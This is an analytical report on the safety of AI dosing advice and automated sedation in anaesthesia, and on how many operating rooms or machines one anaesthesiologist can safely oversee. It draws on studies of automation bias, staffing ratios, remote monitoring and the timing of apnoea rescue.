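Automation bias can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. The experiment closest to anaesthetic dosing took place in a simulated intensive care ward in London. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 doctors to set hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor examined six simulated patients, chose doses, saw advice that supposedly came from an AI system, and could then revise the doses. The researchers had written the advice themselves and made it unsafe for two of the six.

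The doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. When requests for a senior colleague's help are included, the figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92 per cent, which leaves about 6 of the 76 unquestioned. Two junior doctors changed their minds and allowed the unsafe advice after a researcher playing a nurse argued for it.

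Eye tracking of half the doctors showed that they looked more at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, but no more at its explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. They seem to have compared the dose with what they already thought reasonable. This works well for extreme errors, which the researchers had planted, but it may miss a dose that is only moderately wrong. The doctors also had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients.

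Wrong suggestions made radiologists much less accurate in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

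A clinician who gives the same wrong answer as the software might have made that mistake anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* allowed for this by also generating advice that the doctors never saw. Doctors made the same wrong diagnosis as the software in 29 of 51 consultations (57 per cent) when they could see its wrong advice, compared with 19 of 47 (40 per cent) when the wrong advice was hidden. The difference could be due to chance, and even if it is real, seeing the advice caused only a minority of the shared errors.

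Doubting a recommendation doesn't always stop people from accepting it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

Dermatologists, by contrast, relied too little on the software in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They kept their own answer 86 per cent of the time when they were right and the software was wrong, but switched only 10 per cent of the time when they were wrong and the software was right. Clinicians who behave like this avoid most bad advice, but the software does little to correct their mistakes.

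These results do not give a single rate that would apply to anaesthesia. An anaesthesiologist can usually see the effect of a wrong propofol dose on the monitors within minutes, while a misread mammogram may go unnoticed for months. But the anaesthesiologist has less time than a radiologist to think before acting.

### Skill after the software is withdrawn

The best evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish observational study in which experienced endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of unaided colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced such software. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it.

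A Norwegian trial did not find this effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

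| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced group while they had it. Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using the software for other patients when they did the unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. The loss of skill may therefore be temporary. But the Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for experienced endoscopists includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

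Spotting a polyp is a different skill from adjusting a dose. The relevant test for anaesthesia, which none of these studies ran, would be whether doctors who had used dose advice for months could still manage propofol well without it.

### Whether the physician stays in charge

The case for advice over automatic control is that the physician can use information the software lacks, such as the patient's history or a warning from the surgeon. Responsibility also stays with one person. Chen, Xue and colleagues say ZW-AA-001 remains advisory even when the BIS falls below 30 or the mean arterial pressure below 60. Because the physician already sets the doses, they do not have to take over suddenly if the software fails.

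The objection to such software is that people stop checking advice that is usually right. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes users as least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* therefore questions whether "the system advises and the clinician decides" accurately describes what will happen in practice. Dividing attention among several patients would make the problem worse.

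Festor and colleagues' figures show why careful checking may be hard to sustain. If a program made 1,000 recommendations and 10 were unsafe, doctors who behaved as they did in the simulation would refuse about 8 of the unsafe ones, but also 287 of the 990 safe ones. Only about 3 per cent of their refusals would prevent an unsafe dose. ZW-AA-001 produced 7,630 recommendations in 1,008 operations, or between seven and eight per patient, so a busy anaesthesiologist could reach 1,000 within months. By then, most people would probably be less suspicious, which would be reasonable for the safe advice but would also make them miss more of the unsafe advice.

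*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice, though the mammogram experiment shows that they are still quite susceptible to it. Experienced anaesthesiologists with one patient and time to think are therefore probably best at catching incorrect advice, but they also need advice the least.

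An anaesthesiologist who accepts every recommendation is in effect part of a closed loop, passing the software's doses to the pump. The evaluation of ZW-AA-001 did not test how that loop would behave, because no patient responded to a dose the software recommended.

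## One anaesthesiologist covering several operating rooms

A US anaesthesiologist who covers several operating rooms works in an anaesthesia care team. Each room has a nurse anaesthetist, an anaesthesiologist assistant or a resident (a doctor in specialist training) who stays there and runs the anaesthetic. The anaesthesiologist moves between rooms, takes part in the hardest stages and comes when a colleague calls.

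### Medicare's four-case limit

Medicare calls close oversight of this kind medical direction. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets the conditions in *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings* (2022). A physician may direct no more than four cases at once and has seven duties to each patient.

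Before the operation, the physician examines the patient and prescribes the anaesthesia plan. During the operation, the physician personally takes part in the most demanding stages, including induction (making the patient unconscious) and emergence (waking the patient) where these apply, and makes sure that a qualified person does everything else. The physician also checks on the anaesthetic "at frequent intervals", which the regulation does not define in minutes, and stays physically present and available for emergencies. After the operation, the physician provides post-anaesthesia care.

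The agency's claims instructions, *Payment for Moderate Sedation Services* (2017), allow a directing physician to do other tasks, such as dealing with a short emergency nearby, giving an epidural to a woman in labour, receiving the next surgical patients and checking people in the recovery room. A physician who leaves the area for more than a short time, or spends a long time on one emergency, no longer meets the conditions. Every overlapping case counts towards the limit of four, even if only one of the patients has Medicare.

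Medicare enforces the limit through payment. It pays for anaesthesia in units, with a fixed number of base units for each type of procedure and one time unit for every 15 minutes. A physician who works alone receives the full amount, and one who directs two, three or four cases at once receives half the amount for each. Directing more than four counts as "medical supervision", for which the physician receives only three base units per case, plus one time unit if his or her presence at induction is documented. CMS describes the three units as payment for the physician's work before surgery.

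Suppose every operation carries five base units and lasts two hours, which adds eight time units. A physician working alone earns 13 units. One who directs four rooms earns 6.5 from each, or 26 in total. If the physician takes on a fifth room, the total drops to 15 units, or 20 if the physician attends every induction. The physician would then need at least seven rooms to earn as much as with four. These figures exclude payments to the nurse anaesthetists, whom Medicare pays separately.

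Medicare's limit of four rooms per physician is a condition of payment, not a legal limit on practice. It still affects patients with other insurance. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, explain that many hospitals do not tell clinicians how a patient is insured, and so apply Medicare's rules to everyone.

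### Stricter limits for trainees and in the UK

In the United States, accreditation rules allow an anaesthesiologist to supervise no more than two residents (doctors in training) at a time. An anaesthesiologist can therefore cover three or four rooms only when nurse anaesthetists or anaesthesiologist assistants staff them.

Most people who give anaesthesia in the UK are doctors, according to the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Safer Staffing for the Delivery of Anaesthesia Services*. Fully qualified specialists usually need no supervision, so they do not need a second doctor covering several rooms. Some hospitals also employ anaesthesia associates, who have much shorter training than doctors and always need close supervision.

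The college leaves each department to decide how many people one clinician can safely supervise. It warns that anyone covering more than one room may have to be in two places at once. It tells departments to provide "floating" anaesthetists, who have no patients of their own and can go where they are needed. A department needs more floaters as more of its rooms share a doctor. A hospital should therefore always have more anaesthesia staff on duty than places where patients are under anaesthesia. The college makes no exception for lists of quick, simple operations, because emergencies can still occur.

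### The chance that two rooms need the physician at once

The risk of having to be in two places at once rises faster than the number of rooms. Suppose that each room needs the anaesthesiologist 10 per cent of the time, and that the needs of one room are independent of the needs of the others. With four rooms, the chance that none needs the physician at a given moment is 0.9^4, or 65.6 per cent. The chance that exactly one does is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9^3, or 29.2 per cent. That leaves 5.2 per cent of the time when two or more rooms need the same person. For *n* rooms, the formula is:

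1 − 0.9^n − n × 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1)

| Rooms | Share of time when two or more need the physician | Minutes in an eight-hour day | Chance that a room in need has a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 5 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 13 | 19% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 25 | 27% |
| 8 | 18.7% | 90 | 52% |

The overlap grows quickly because any pair of rooms can conflict. Two rooms make one pair, four make six and eight make 28.

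The last column, which matters most to a patient in trouble, gives the chance that when one room needs the physician, at least one other room does too. With eight rooms, that chance is more than half, even though each room needs the physician for only 10 per cent of the day.

Conflicts are less common when physicians share a larger group of rooms. If one physician covers three rooms, two or more of them need the physician at once 2.8 per cent of the time. If eight physicians cover 24 rooms and any of them can go to any room, the ratio is the same, but more than eight rooms need a physician at once only 0.03 per cent of the time, because quiet rooms offset busy ones across the whole suite.

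All of this assumes that needs arise at random, and in a hospital they do not.

### The first cases of the day

Most operating rooms open at about the same time, so many patients need an anaesthesiologist for induction within the same half hour. Suppose four rooms each need the physician for 48 minutes, or 10 per cent, of an eight-hour day. With random timing, two or more rooms need the physician at once for about 25 minutes a day, and all four do for only about three seconds. If 22 of each room's 48 minutes come at the very start of the day, the total time with any conflict rises only slightly, to about 30 minutes, but all four rooms need the physician at once for 22 of them.

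Epstein and Dexter measured this effect using a year of electronic records from 24 operating rooms at Thomas Jefferson University in Philadelphia. For each minute of the day, they counted the rooms in use and the rooms in a critical portion of a case, when an anaesthesiologist ought to be present. For a general anaesthetic, the first critical portion ran from the patient's arrival in the room until three minutes after the breathing tube went in, and another covered the three minutes after the tube came out. Critical portions also included nerve blocks, turning a patient face down, and sustained danger signs such as an oxygen saturation below 90 per cent for two minutes.

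They then worked out whether a given number of anaesthesiologists could have covered every critical portion. They assumed that any free anaesthesiologist could help in any room, and they ignored shortages of less than five minutes. Because of both choices, shortages might be more common in practice than in these results. The table shows the percentage of days with at least one shortage.

| Staffing | Whole day | After 8 a.m., leaving out staff breaks | After 8 a.m., including staff breaks |
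|---|---|---|---|
| One anaesthesiologist for two rooms | 35% | 0% | 2% |
| One anaesthesiologist for three rooms | 99% | 14% | 62% |

When each anaesthesiologist covers two rooms, the morning rush accounts for almost all of the shortages. On at least 96 per cent of days, the number of rooms that needed an anaesthesiologist peaked at or before 8 a.m.

Random timing could not produce these figures. With one anaesthesiologist for every two rooms, the 24-room suite would have 12 anaesthesiologists. If each room needed one 10 per cent of the time at random, more than 12 rooms would need one at once less than one ten-millionth of the time. Even at 20 per cent, this would happen for about six seconds in an eight-hour day. In the Philadelphia records, it happened for at least five minutes on more than a third of days. Sharing physicians helps little when every room starts together, because all the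 rooms are busy at the same time.

The critical part of a first case lasted 22.2 minutes on average, close to the 22 minutes that observers measured at Yale-New Haven Hospital. If one anaesthesiologist has two patients ready and nobody else is free, the second patient waits about 22 minutes. With four rooms, the third patient would wait about 44 minutes and the fourth about 67.

These durations also suggest that 10 per cent is a low estimate for many operations. Adding the three minutes after the tube comes out gives about 25 minutes per case, which is 10 per cent of a four-hour operation but 21 per cent of a two-hour one. At 21 per cent, four rooms would have a conflict about a fifth of the time even with random timing, and more often with shorter operations. A French simulation by Paoletti and Marty, which Epstein and Dexter set out to test, also found a higher risk with short cases, and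 one floating anaesthesiologist greatly reduced that risk.

A hospital can avoid the morning shortage by having extra anaesthesiologists on duty until about 8 a.m. or by starting some rooms later. Epstein and Dexter point out that either solution uses up some of the savings. Once each anaesthesiologist covers three rooms, the hospital also needs more nurse anaesthetists to relieve colleagues for lunch, as the jump from 14 to 62 per cent shows.

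The start of the day is the busiest time for the physician, but not necessarily the most dangerous for a patient. Epstein and Dexter counted how many rooms needed a physician at once, which does not measure the risk in each case. They cite a study by Wright and colleagues that did measure it, in which operations starting after 3 p.m. had the highest proportion of adverse events.

### The dispute over "lapses"

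Epstein and Dexter called each shortage a "supervision lapse", and the American Society of Anesthesiologists objected strongly. Abouleish and Stead, from the society's committee on practice management, wrote that the study had found overlaps rather than lapses. It had calculated from recorded times when anaesthesiologists would have been needed in too many rooms, without checking where the anaesthesiologists actually were. In practice, they argued, a team delays a case until the anaesthesiologist is free.

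The society's officers made a similar point in their own letter. They distinguished a wait of a few minutes for induction, which is at worst an inconvenience, from a patient's deterioration while the physician is busy elsewhere, which is a danger. They also thought the study kept the physician in the room too long at the start of each case, and said that Medicare's rules do not require this.

The critics are right about the word. Epstein and Dexter agreed in their reply that a shortage would often mean only a late start, and they reported in their paper that sustained danger signs made up 14.7 per cent of critical minutes. In the earlier example, each room would then have an emergency about 1.5 per cent of the time, and two of four rooms would have emergencies at once for only about 37 seconds in an eight-hour day.

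A more likely problem is an emergency in one room while the physician is inducing anaesthesia in another. In the example, when one room has an emergency, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one of the other three also needs the physician, usually for something routine. The physician may be unable to leave an unconscious patient whose airway is not yet secure. Until the physician can come, the patient with the emergency depends on the professional in that room.

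The objection also assumes that teams wait for the anaesthesiologist. Hospitals closely monitor whether the first cases start on time, so an anaesthesiologist with three patients ready has a reason to let an experienced nurse anaesthetist begin alone. Several of Epstein and Dexter's colleagues told them that this was acceptable for straightforward cases if the anaesthesiologist was immediately available. The society's officers dismissed the remark as hearsay that "does not reflect the standard of care". An anaesthesiologist who missed inductions would also fail to meet Medicare's conditions for medical direction, so the society had a financial as well as a professional reason to reject the practice. The records cannot show how often nurse anaesthetists begin alone.

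### Deaths and complications at each staffing ratio

Burns and colleagues (2022) studied patient outcomes in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*. They analysed the records of 578,815 adults who had major inpatient operations, other than heart surgery, at 23 US hospitals from January 2010 to October 2017.

They measured overlap from the times when anaesthesiologists signed in and out of each case, and calculated an average staffing ratio weighted by time. If an anaesthesiologist covered two rooms for the first hour of a three-hour operation and four for the other two hours, that patient's ratio would be (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) ÷ 3, or 3.3.

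Anaesthesiologists do not take on extra rooms at random, so the researchers used propensity scores to make the groups comparable. A propensity score is a patient's estimated chance of being in a given group, based on the patient's characteristics. Matching patients on this score gives each group a similar mix of illnesses, operations and hospitals. The outcome was death within 30 days or a major cardiac, respiratory, gastrointestinal, urinary, bleeding or infectious complication.

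| Average overlapping operations | Patients | Adjusted risk of death or major complication | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | Comparison group |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.08) |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 1.15 (1.09 to 1.21) |

The other 48,555 patients had an anaesthesiologist who covered only their operation.

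The absolute risk of death or a major complication was 0.19 percentage points higher when the anaesthesiologist covered two to three operations, and 0.69 points higher with three to four, than when the anaesthesiologist covered up to two. If the extra rooms caused the whole difference, they harmed about one more patient in every 530 in the middle group and one more in every 145 in the highest. The total would be roughly 870 patients at these hospitals over almost eight years.

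The effect is small for any one patient, but it would matter to a hospital deciding how to staff thousands of operations. Kheterpal, one of the researchers, advised people having high-risk surgery to ask how their anaesthesia team usually works, and said more research was needed to replicate the finding, according to the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload*.

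### Other explanations for the difference

The study prompted three letters to *JAMA Surgery*, by Dutton, Tsai and Hudson (2023), Hermanides, Schober and Avis (2023) and Niño, Raffán and Madrid (2023), all titled *Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio and Surgical Outcome*. Kheterpal, Burns and Mashour (2023) replied in the same issue.

The most serious objection to this kind of study is confounding, in which some other factor affects both the staffing and the outcome. Matching can balance only the factors that were recorded. An anaesthesiologist may cover four rooms because several colleagues are ill, on a day when the wards are also short of nurses. The patients might then do worse because of the nursing shortage rather than the anaesthesiologist's workload.

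Confounding could also hide part of a real effect. A sensible scheduler gives fewer rooms to an anaesthesiologist with a very sick patient. If the records missed some of that illness, patients at the lower ratios would have been sicker than they appeared, and the true extra risk at higher ratios would be larger than the study found.

The E-value measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result. For a relative risk RR, it equals RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). The highest group's risk was 1.14 times the comparison group's, which gives an E-value of about 1.5. A hidden factor could explain the whole difference if it made complications 1.5 times as likely and was 1.5 times as common among patients in the highest group. For the middle group, whose risk was 4 per cent higher, the E-value is only about 1.2. A badly staffed ward could plausibly have an effect of that size, so this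 increase is weak evidence on its own. The 14 per cent increase is harder to dismiss, and a real effect is more likely because risk rose at both steps.

The outcome measure has weaknesses too. It came from the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign at discharge, and coding habits vary. It also counts a urinary complication the same as a death, so the overall figures do not show whether more patients died. Some complications, such as infections, depend heavily on the surgeon and the ward.

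According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality*, the researchers excluded cases in which the anaesthesiologist gave the anaesthetic personally and cases in which residents provided 25 per cent or more of the care. Because of the first exclusion, the results do not compare a physician working alone with a care team. The second probably made the comparison between coverage ratios fairer, because an anaesthesiologist may supervise at most two residents, so those cases would have clustered at the lower ratios. Teaching cases may also differ from others in ways that matching would miss. But the findings may not apply to operations where residents do much of the work.

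No group in the study had an anaesthesiologist covering more than four operations on average, so it would be unsafe to extend the trend to six or eight. The patients were having major surgery, with a baseline risk of about 5 per cent, so the absolute differences would probably be much smaller for healthy people having minor procedures.

An average ratio can also hide the moments that worried Epstein and Dexter. Suppose an anaesthesiologist covers four rooms for the first half hour of a two-hour operation and only one for the rest. The average is 1.75, which puts the patient in the comparison group, even though patients in the three other rooms may have needed the physician during induction. Another patient's anaesthesiologist might cover three rooms throughout, while the other two patients are stable in the middle of long operations. The study would give that patient the higher ratio, although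 the physician was free to come at any time. To find out whether competing demands cause the extra complications, researchers would need to record how many other patients needed the anaesthesiologist at induction, at emergence and whenever something went wrong.

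## One physician overseeing several automated machines

An anaesthesiologist who covers four operating rooms has a trained colleague in each. If machines controlled the drugs, a hospital might try to do without those colleagues. One anaesthesiologist would then be responsible for several patients at once. A machine would adjust or limit each patient's dose, and nobody in the room would be trained in general anaesthesia.

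### Who has proposed it

Ethicon came closest to proposing this. When it applied for approval of Sedasys, it wanted a label letting a physician or nurse use the machine without an anaesthesiologist present, according to Medical Device Daily. It later accepted the FDA's on-site condition, but Paul Bruggeman, the general manager of Sedasys, still said in the Americus Times-Recorder in 2015 that "there doesn't need to be an anesthesiologist participating anymore". Joseph Sferra, who ran surgical services at the Toledo hospital, hoped to use the machine in larger areas than endoscopy.

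Neither the company nor the FDA specified how many machines one anaesthesiologist could oversee, but hospitals have a financial incentive to make the number high. Keeping an anaesthesiologist free for a single Sedasys room saves nothing on that person's salary, and the savings grow with each extra room the same person covers.

Developers of closed-loop systems have made more modest claims. *Robotic Anesthesia*, by the group behind McSleepy, argues that robots are precise and never tire, but expects the anaesthesiologist to work "hand in hand" with them. McGill University's *World first* compares McSleepy to the automatic transmission of a car, which still needs a driver. McSleepy also needs someone in the room who can follow the operation and press a button when the team starts preparing the patient for surgery, at the first incision and 20 minutes before the end. That person can press another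 button to block the muscle relaxant if the patient is hard to ventilate by mask, because paralysing such a patient could be fatal.

### Three ways to staff the bedside

The proposal has three versions, which differ in who stays with the patient.

| With the patient | On call | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse who only runs the machine and monitors the patient | One anaesthesiologist for several rooms | Routine sedation with Sedasys |
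| A technician who runs the machine | One anaesthesiologist for several rooms | Apparently none |
| Only the team doing the procedure | Nobody | Sedation without the machine |

Virginia Mason in Seattle came closest to having one anaesthesiologist on call for several nurses. It had more than one Sedasys machine, a nurse with each patient and an anaesthesia professional in the building. But that professional did not direct the sedation, and Lin and colleagues do not say whether one person was on call for all the machines. The hospital's results therefore show how well nurses and endoscopists managed with help nearby, but not how many patients one physician could oversee.

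A technician would be cheaper than a nurse and could keep the sensors in place and respond to simple alarms. Most technicians, however, could not judge whether to give more propofol or ventilate a patient with a mask. A hospital could teach them, but longer training would reduce the saving.

In some Swiss endoscopy teams, nurses both gave propofol and assisted the endoscopist. These teams came close to working without anyone outside the operating team, but they did not use a Sedasys machine. The 2007 Sedasys trial also had no anaesthesiologist at the bedside, but a nurse ran the sedation.

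None of this experience involved general anaesthesia. In the Japanese trials of closed-loop systems, an anaesthesiologist stayed with each patient.

### Anaesthesia controlled from another continent

In 2010, doctors in Montreal controlled the anaesthesia of 20 patients having thyroid surgery in Pisa, Italy. *Transcontinental anaesthesia* (Arbeid and Giunta, 2013) reports that a computer in Montreal controlled another in Pisa over a standard internet connection. The Montreal team watched through four cameras, and the operations lasted from 45 minutes to three hours, according to Digital Health's *McGill pioneers remote anaesthesia* (2010).

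BIS stayed within 20 per cent of its target of 45 (between 36 and 54) for 69 per cent of the time after induction. Pain control, judged by a score based on heart rate and blood pressure, was good or excellent 92 per cent of the time. All 20 anaesthetics succeeded, but with so few patients the true failure rate could still have been as high as one in seven.

The experiment used more anaesthesiologists per patient than usual. Backup anaesthesiologists stood ready in Pisa, according to McGill University's *Exciting experiment sees Montreal doctors use webcams to administer anaesthesia to patients* (2013). The local team could override Montreal at any time, and an automated system would take over if the connection failed. The trial shows that a physician can adjust the drugs from 6,000 kilometres away, but a patient who stopped breathing would still have needed someone in Pisa.

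Thomas Hemmerling, who led the study, suggested using the system in remote parts of Canada and in developing countries, where non-specialists often give anaesthesia. The case for it is stronger there than where it would replace a specialist in the room, because a specialist could remotely supervise the care of patients who would otherwise have none.

### A control tower for operating rooms

A much larger trial, TECTONICS, tested remote monitoring at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis. Anaesthesia staff from Washington University watched up to 54 operating rooms at once from a centre called the Anesthesiology Control Tower, which had at least one anaesthesiologist and one research coordinator on duty. Their screens showed live patient data, automatic alerts and each patient's predicted risk of complications. They reviewed anaesthetic plans and advised the clinicians in the rooms by message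 or phone.

In *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes*, King, Fritz and colleagues (2025) analysed 71,927 adults who had surgery between July 2019 and January 2023. Each day the investigators randomly assigned every operating room to telemedicine support or usual care.

| Outcome | Remote support | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
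|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.01 (0.87 to 1.16) |
| Respiratory failure | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.09) |
| Acute kidney injury | 7.0% | 7.1% | 0.99 (0.92 to 1.06) |
| Delirium in intensive care | 32.6% | 32.1% | 1.02 (0.94 to 1.10) |

Remote support made no detectable difference to any of the four outcomes. Tower staff reviewed the plans of 11,812 of the 35,302 patients in their group but passed on alerts for only 2,044. In a sample of these alerts, clinicians followed the advice about half the time.

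The trial could have missed a real benefit to those 2,044 patients because it averaged deaths over the whole group. If 5 per cent of them would otherwise have died and the alerts prevented a fifth of those deaths, about 20 people would have been saved. The death rate of the whole group would have fallen by only 0.06 percentage points, far too little for the trial to detect.

The trial also could not measure the tower's value in the worst emergencies, because both groups received the most urgent warnings. For ethical reasons, the tower's staff still warned clinicians in the usual-care rooms when a patient seemed to be in imminent danger, for example from receiving no anaesthetic.

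*The Anesthesiology Control Tower*, from AHRQ, the US federal agency that funded earlier work on the tower, reports better compliance with standards of care and better control of blood pressure, temperature and blood sugar. TECTONICS, however, found no significant difference in low blood pressure, body temperature or high blood sugar. Both could be right if the tower improved practice throughout the hospital, which is possible because the same clinicians treated patients in both trial groups and many of them took turns in the tower.

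Every room in the TECTONICS trial already had an anaesthesia professional, with an anaesthesiologist directing the care, so the trial tested adding a remote observer rather than replacing the person at the bedside. Remote advice might help more where the bedside staff have no anaesthetic training, but those staff would also be less able to carry it out. The hospital closed the tower on days when it was short of clinical staff, which a hospital relying on remote supervision to cope with a shortage could not do.

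### How many machines one person can attend

Researchers who study people operating several robots estimate how many one person can handle with a simple formula, called fan-out:

machines per operator = (unattended time ÷ attention time) + 1

If a machine can run for 12 minutes unattended and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one physician can oversee five machines (12 ÷ 3 + 1). The physician spends 3 minutes on each machine in turn and returns to the first after 15 minutes, just as it needs attention again.

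This works only if no two machines need attention at the same time. If 12 and 3 minutes are instead averages, requests for attention arise at random, and the physician answers them in order, queueing theory gives these results.

| Machines | Requests made while the physician is busy | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 38% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 55% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 69% | 3.7 |

With five machines, more than two-thirds of requests have to wait, even though the physician is free about a fifth of the time. A wait of almost four minutes is harmless if a machine only needs a new syringe. A physician can also interrupt a routine task for an emergency, unless leaving would endanger another patient who needs hands-on help.

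The formula is even less useful for rare emergencies. In Seattle's first year with Sedasys, about one colonoscopy patient in 1,340 needed mask ventilation. If each infusion lasts 25 minutes, that is one emergency in roughly 33,500 minutes of sedation. If each emergency takes the physician ten minutes, the formula gives about 3,350 machines per physician. That physician would have time for every emergency but could not reach most patients before their oxygen ran low.

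### When a sedated patient stops breathing

The time available for a rescue depends mainly on how much oxygen is in the patient's lungs. In a healthy adult whose airway has closed, the lungs hold roughly 2 litres of gas and the body uses roughly 250 mL of oxygen a minute. Saturation stays above 90 per cent until oxygen falls to about 8 per cent of the gas in the lungs, or 160 mL. By then the blood has also released about 80 mL of oxygen.

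| Before breathing stopped, the patient was breathing | Oxygen in the lungs | Usable oxygen, including blood | Time until saturation reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room air | 14% (280 mL) | 200 mL | 48 seconds |
| Extra oxygen through the nose | 30% (600 mL) | 520 mL | 2 minutes 5 seconds |
| Pure oxygen for several minutes | 85% (1,700 mL) | 1,620 mL | About 6½ minutes |

Saturation then drops quickly, because the lungs have little oxygen left. On the same assumptions, it would reach about 70 per cent a minute later. An obese patient has less time, because the lungs hold less gas and the body uses more oxygen.

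Suppose a patient receiving extra oxygen through the nose stops breathing and does not start again. The alarm sounds after 30 seconds, the threshold the 2007 Sedasys trial used for counting apnoea. The other response times are assumptions. The physician is 90 seconds away. In the right-hand column, the physician must also spend two minutes securing another patient's airway before leaving.

| Event | Physician free | Physician busy |
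|---|---|---|
| Breathing stops | 0:00 | 0:00 |
| Alarm sounds and the pump stops | 0:30 | 0:30 |
| Nurse recognises the problem and lifts the chin | 0:40 | 0:40 |
| Chin lift has failed and nurse calls the physician | 1:00 | 1:00 |
| Saturation reaches 90% | 2:05 | 2:05 |
| Physician arrives | 2:30 | 4:30 |
| Physician starts mask ventilation | 2:45 | 4:45 |
| Saturation at that moment | About 77% | Below 40% |

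A brief fall to such levels does not always cause lasting harm, but no hospital could plan on that. One trial patient on the older drugs fell to 39 per cent without a serious adverse event from sedation.

A busy anaesthesiologist can be delayed for much longer than two minutes. Epstein and Dexter timed tasks that an anaesthesiologist cannot normally interrupt. Spinal or epidural injections took 11 minutes on average, and some nerve blocks took 24. In an emergency, a physician could sometimes stop sooner, but not while a patient was unconscious with an unprotected airway.

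A nurse who can ventilate the patient could start at about 1 minute 15 seconds and restore the oxygen supply before saturation fell to 90 per cent, whether or not the physician was free. The skills of the person at the bedside therefore matter more than the physician's distance from the room. Giving patients pure oxygen beforehand would also give staff more time to respond, though it would delay any warning from the oximeter.

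Most patients who stop breathing start again without a mask, so few would go through this whole sequence. A unit with four rooms that each handle 15 colonoscopies a day would treat about 15,000 patients in 250 working days. At Seattle's rate, about 11 of them would need mask ventilation. If the physician were busy elsewhere a quarter of the time, about three of the 11 would depend on the staff in the room. Seattle's nurses and endoscopists could manage such patients, but a technician who could not use a mask would have to wait for the physician.

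Sonya Pease, chief medical officer of the staffing company TeamHealth Anesthesia, told Ready that hospitals might need a separate response team for anaesthesia emergencies. Hospitals already have cardiac arrest teams, but these come only after the heart has stopped, which is too late to prevent the loss of oxygen.

### Too many alarms and too little context

An anaesthesiologist who received every alarm from several machines would soon have good reason to ignore most of them. In the 2007 trial, 35 per cent of Sedasys colonoscopy patients stopped breathing for more than 30 seconds. At that rate, the four-room unit would have about 21 such patients a day, but at Seattle's rate only one patient in about 22 working days would need mask ventilation. The physician would be alerted to roughly 475 patients with apnoea for every one who needed a mask. (The doses and patients in Seattle differed from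 those in the trial, so this is only a rough ratio.)

The bedside nurse could deal with most alarms and call the physician only when simple measures failed. This would interrupt the physician less often but use up some of the patient's two minutes. *An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures*, which reports the pilot for TECTONICS, proposes that a remote centre sort the alarms instead. It cites earlier studies in which alert fatigue had reduced the benefit of decision support. However, the staff sorting the alarms could dismiss an important one.

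A physician called to an emergency also has to work out what has happened. Sibert told Ready that anaesthesiologists have nightmares about being called in to handle a complex breathing problem. The FDA's condition for Sedasys did not require the anaesthesia professional to see the patient beforehand, so someone arriving mid-procedure might not know how much propofol the patient had received, including any extra doses, or whether the patient had ever been difficult to intubate.

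This matters little in the first seconds after a patient stops breathing, because the physician has to open the airway and give oxygen whatever the cause. It matters more in deciding what to do next. In KevinMD (2013), Sibert asked whether the rule against using Sedasys on a full stomach would exclude patients who have severe reflux or whose gullet or stomach empties poorly. Mask ventilation can push air into the stomach and bring up its contents, which may then enter the lungs.

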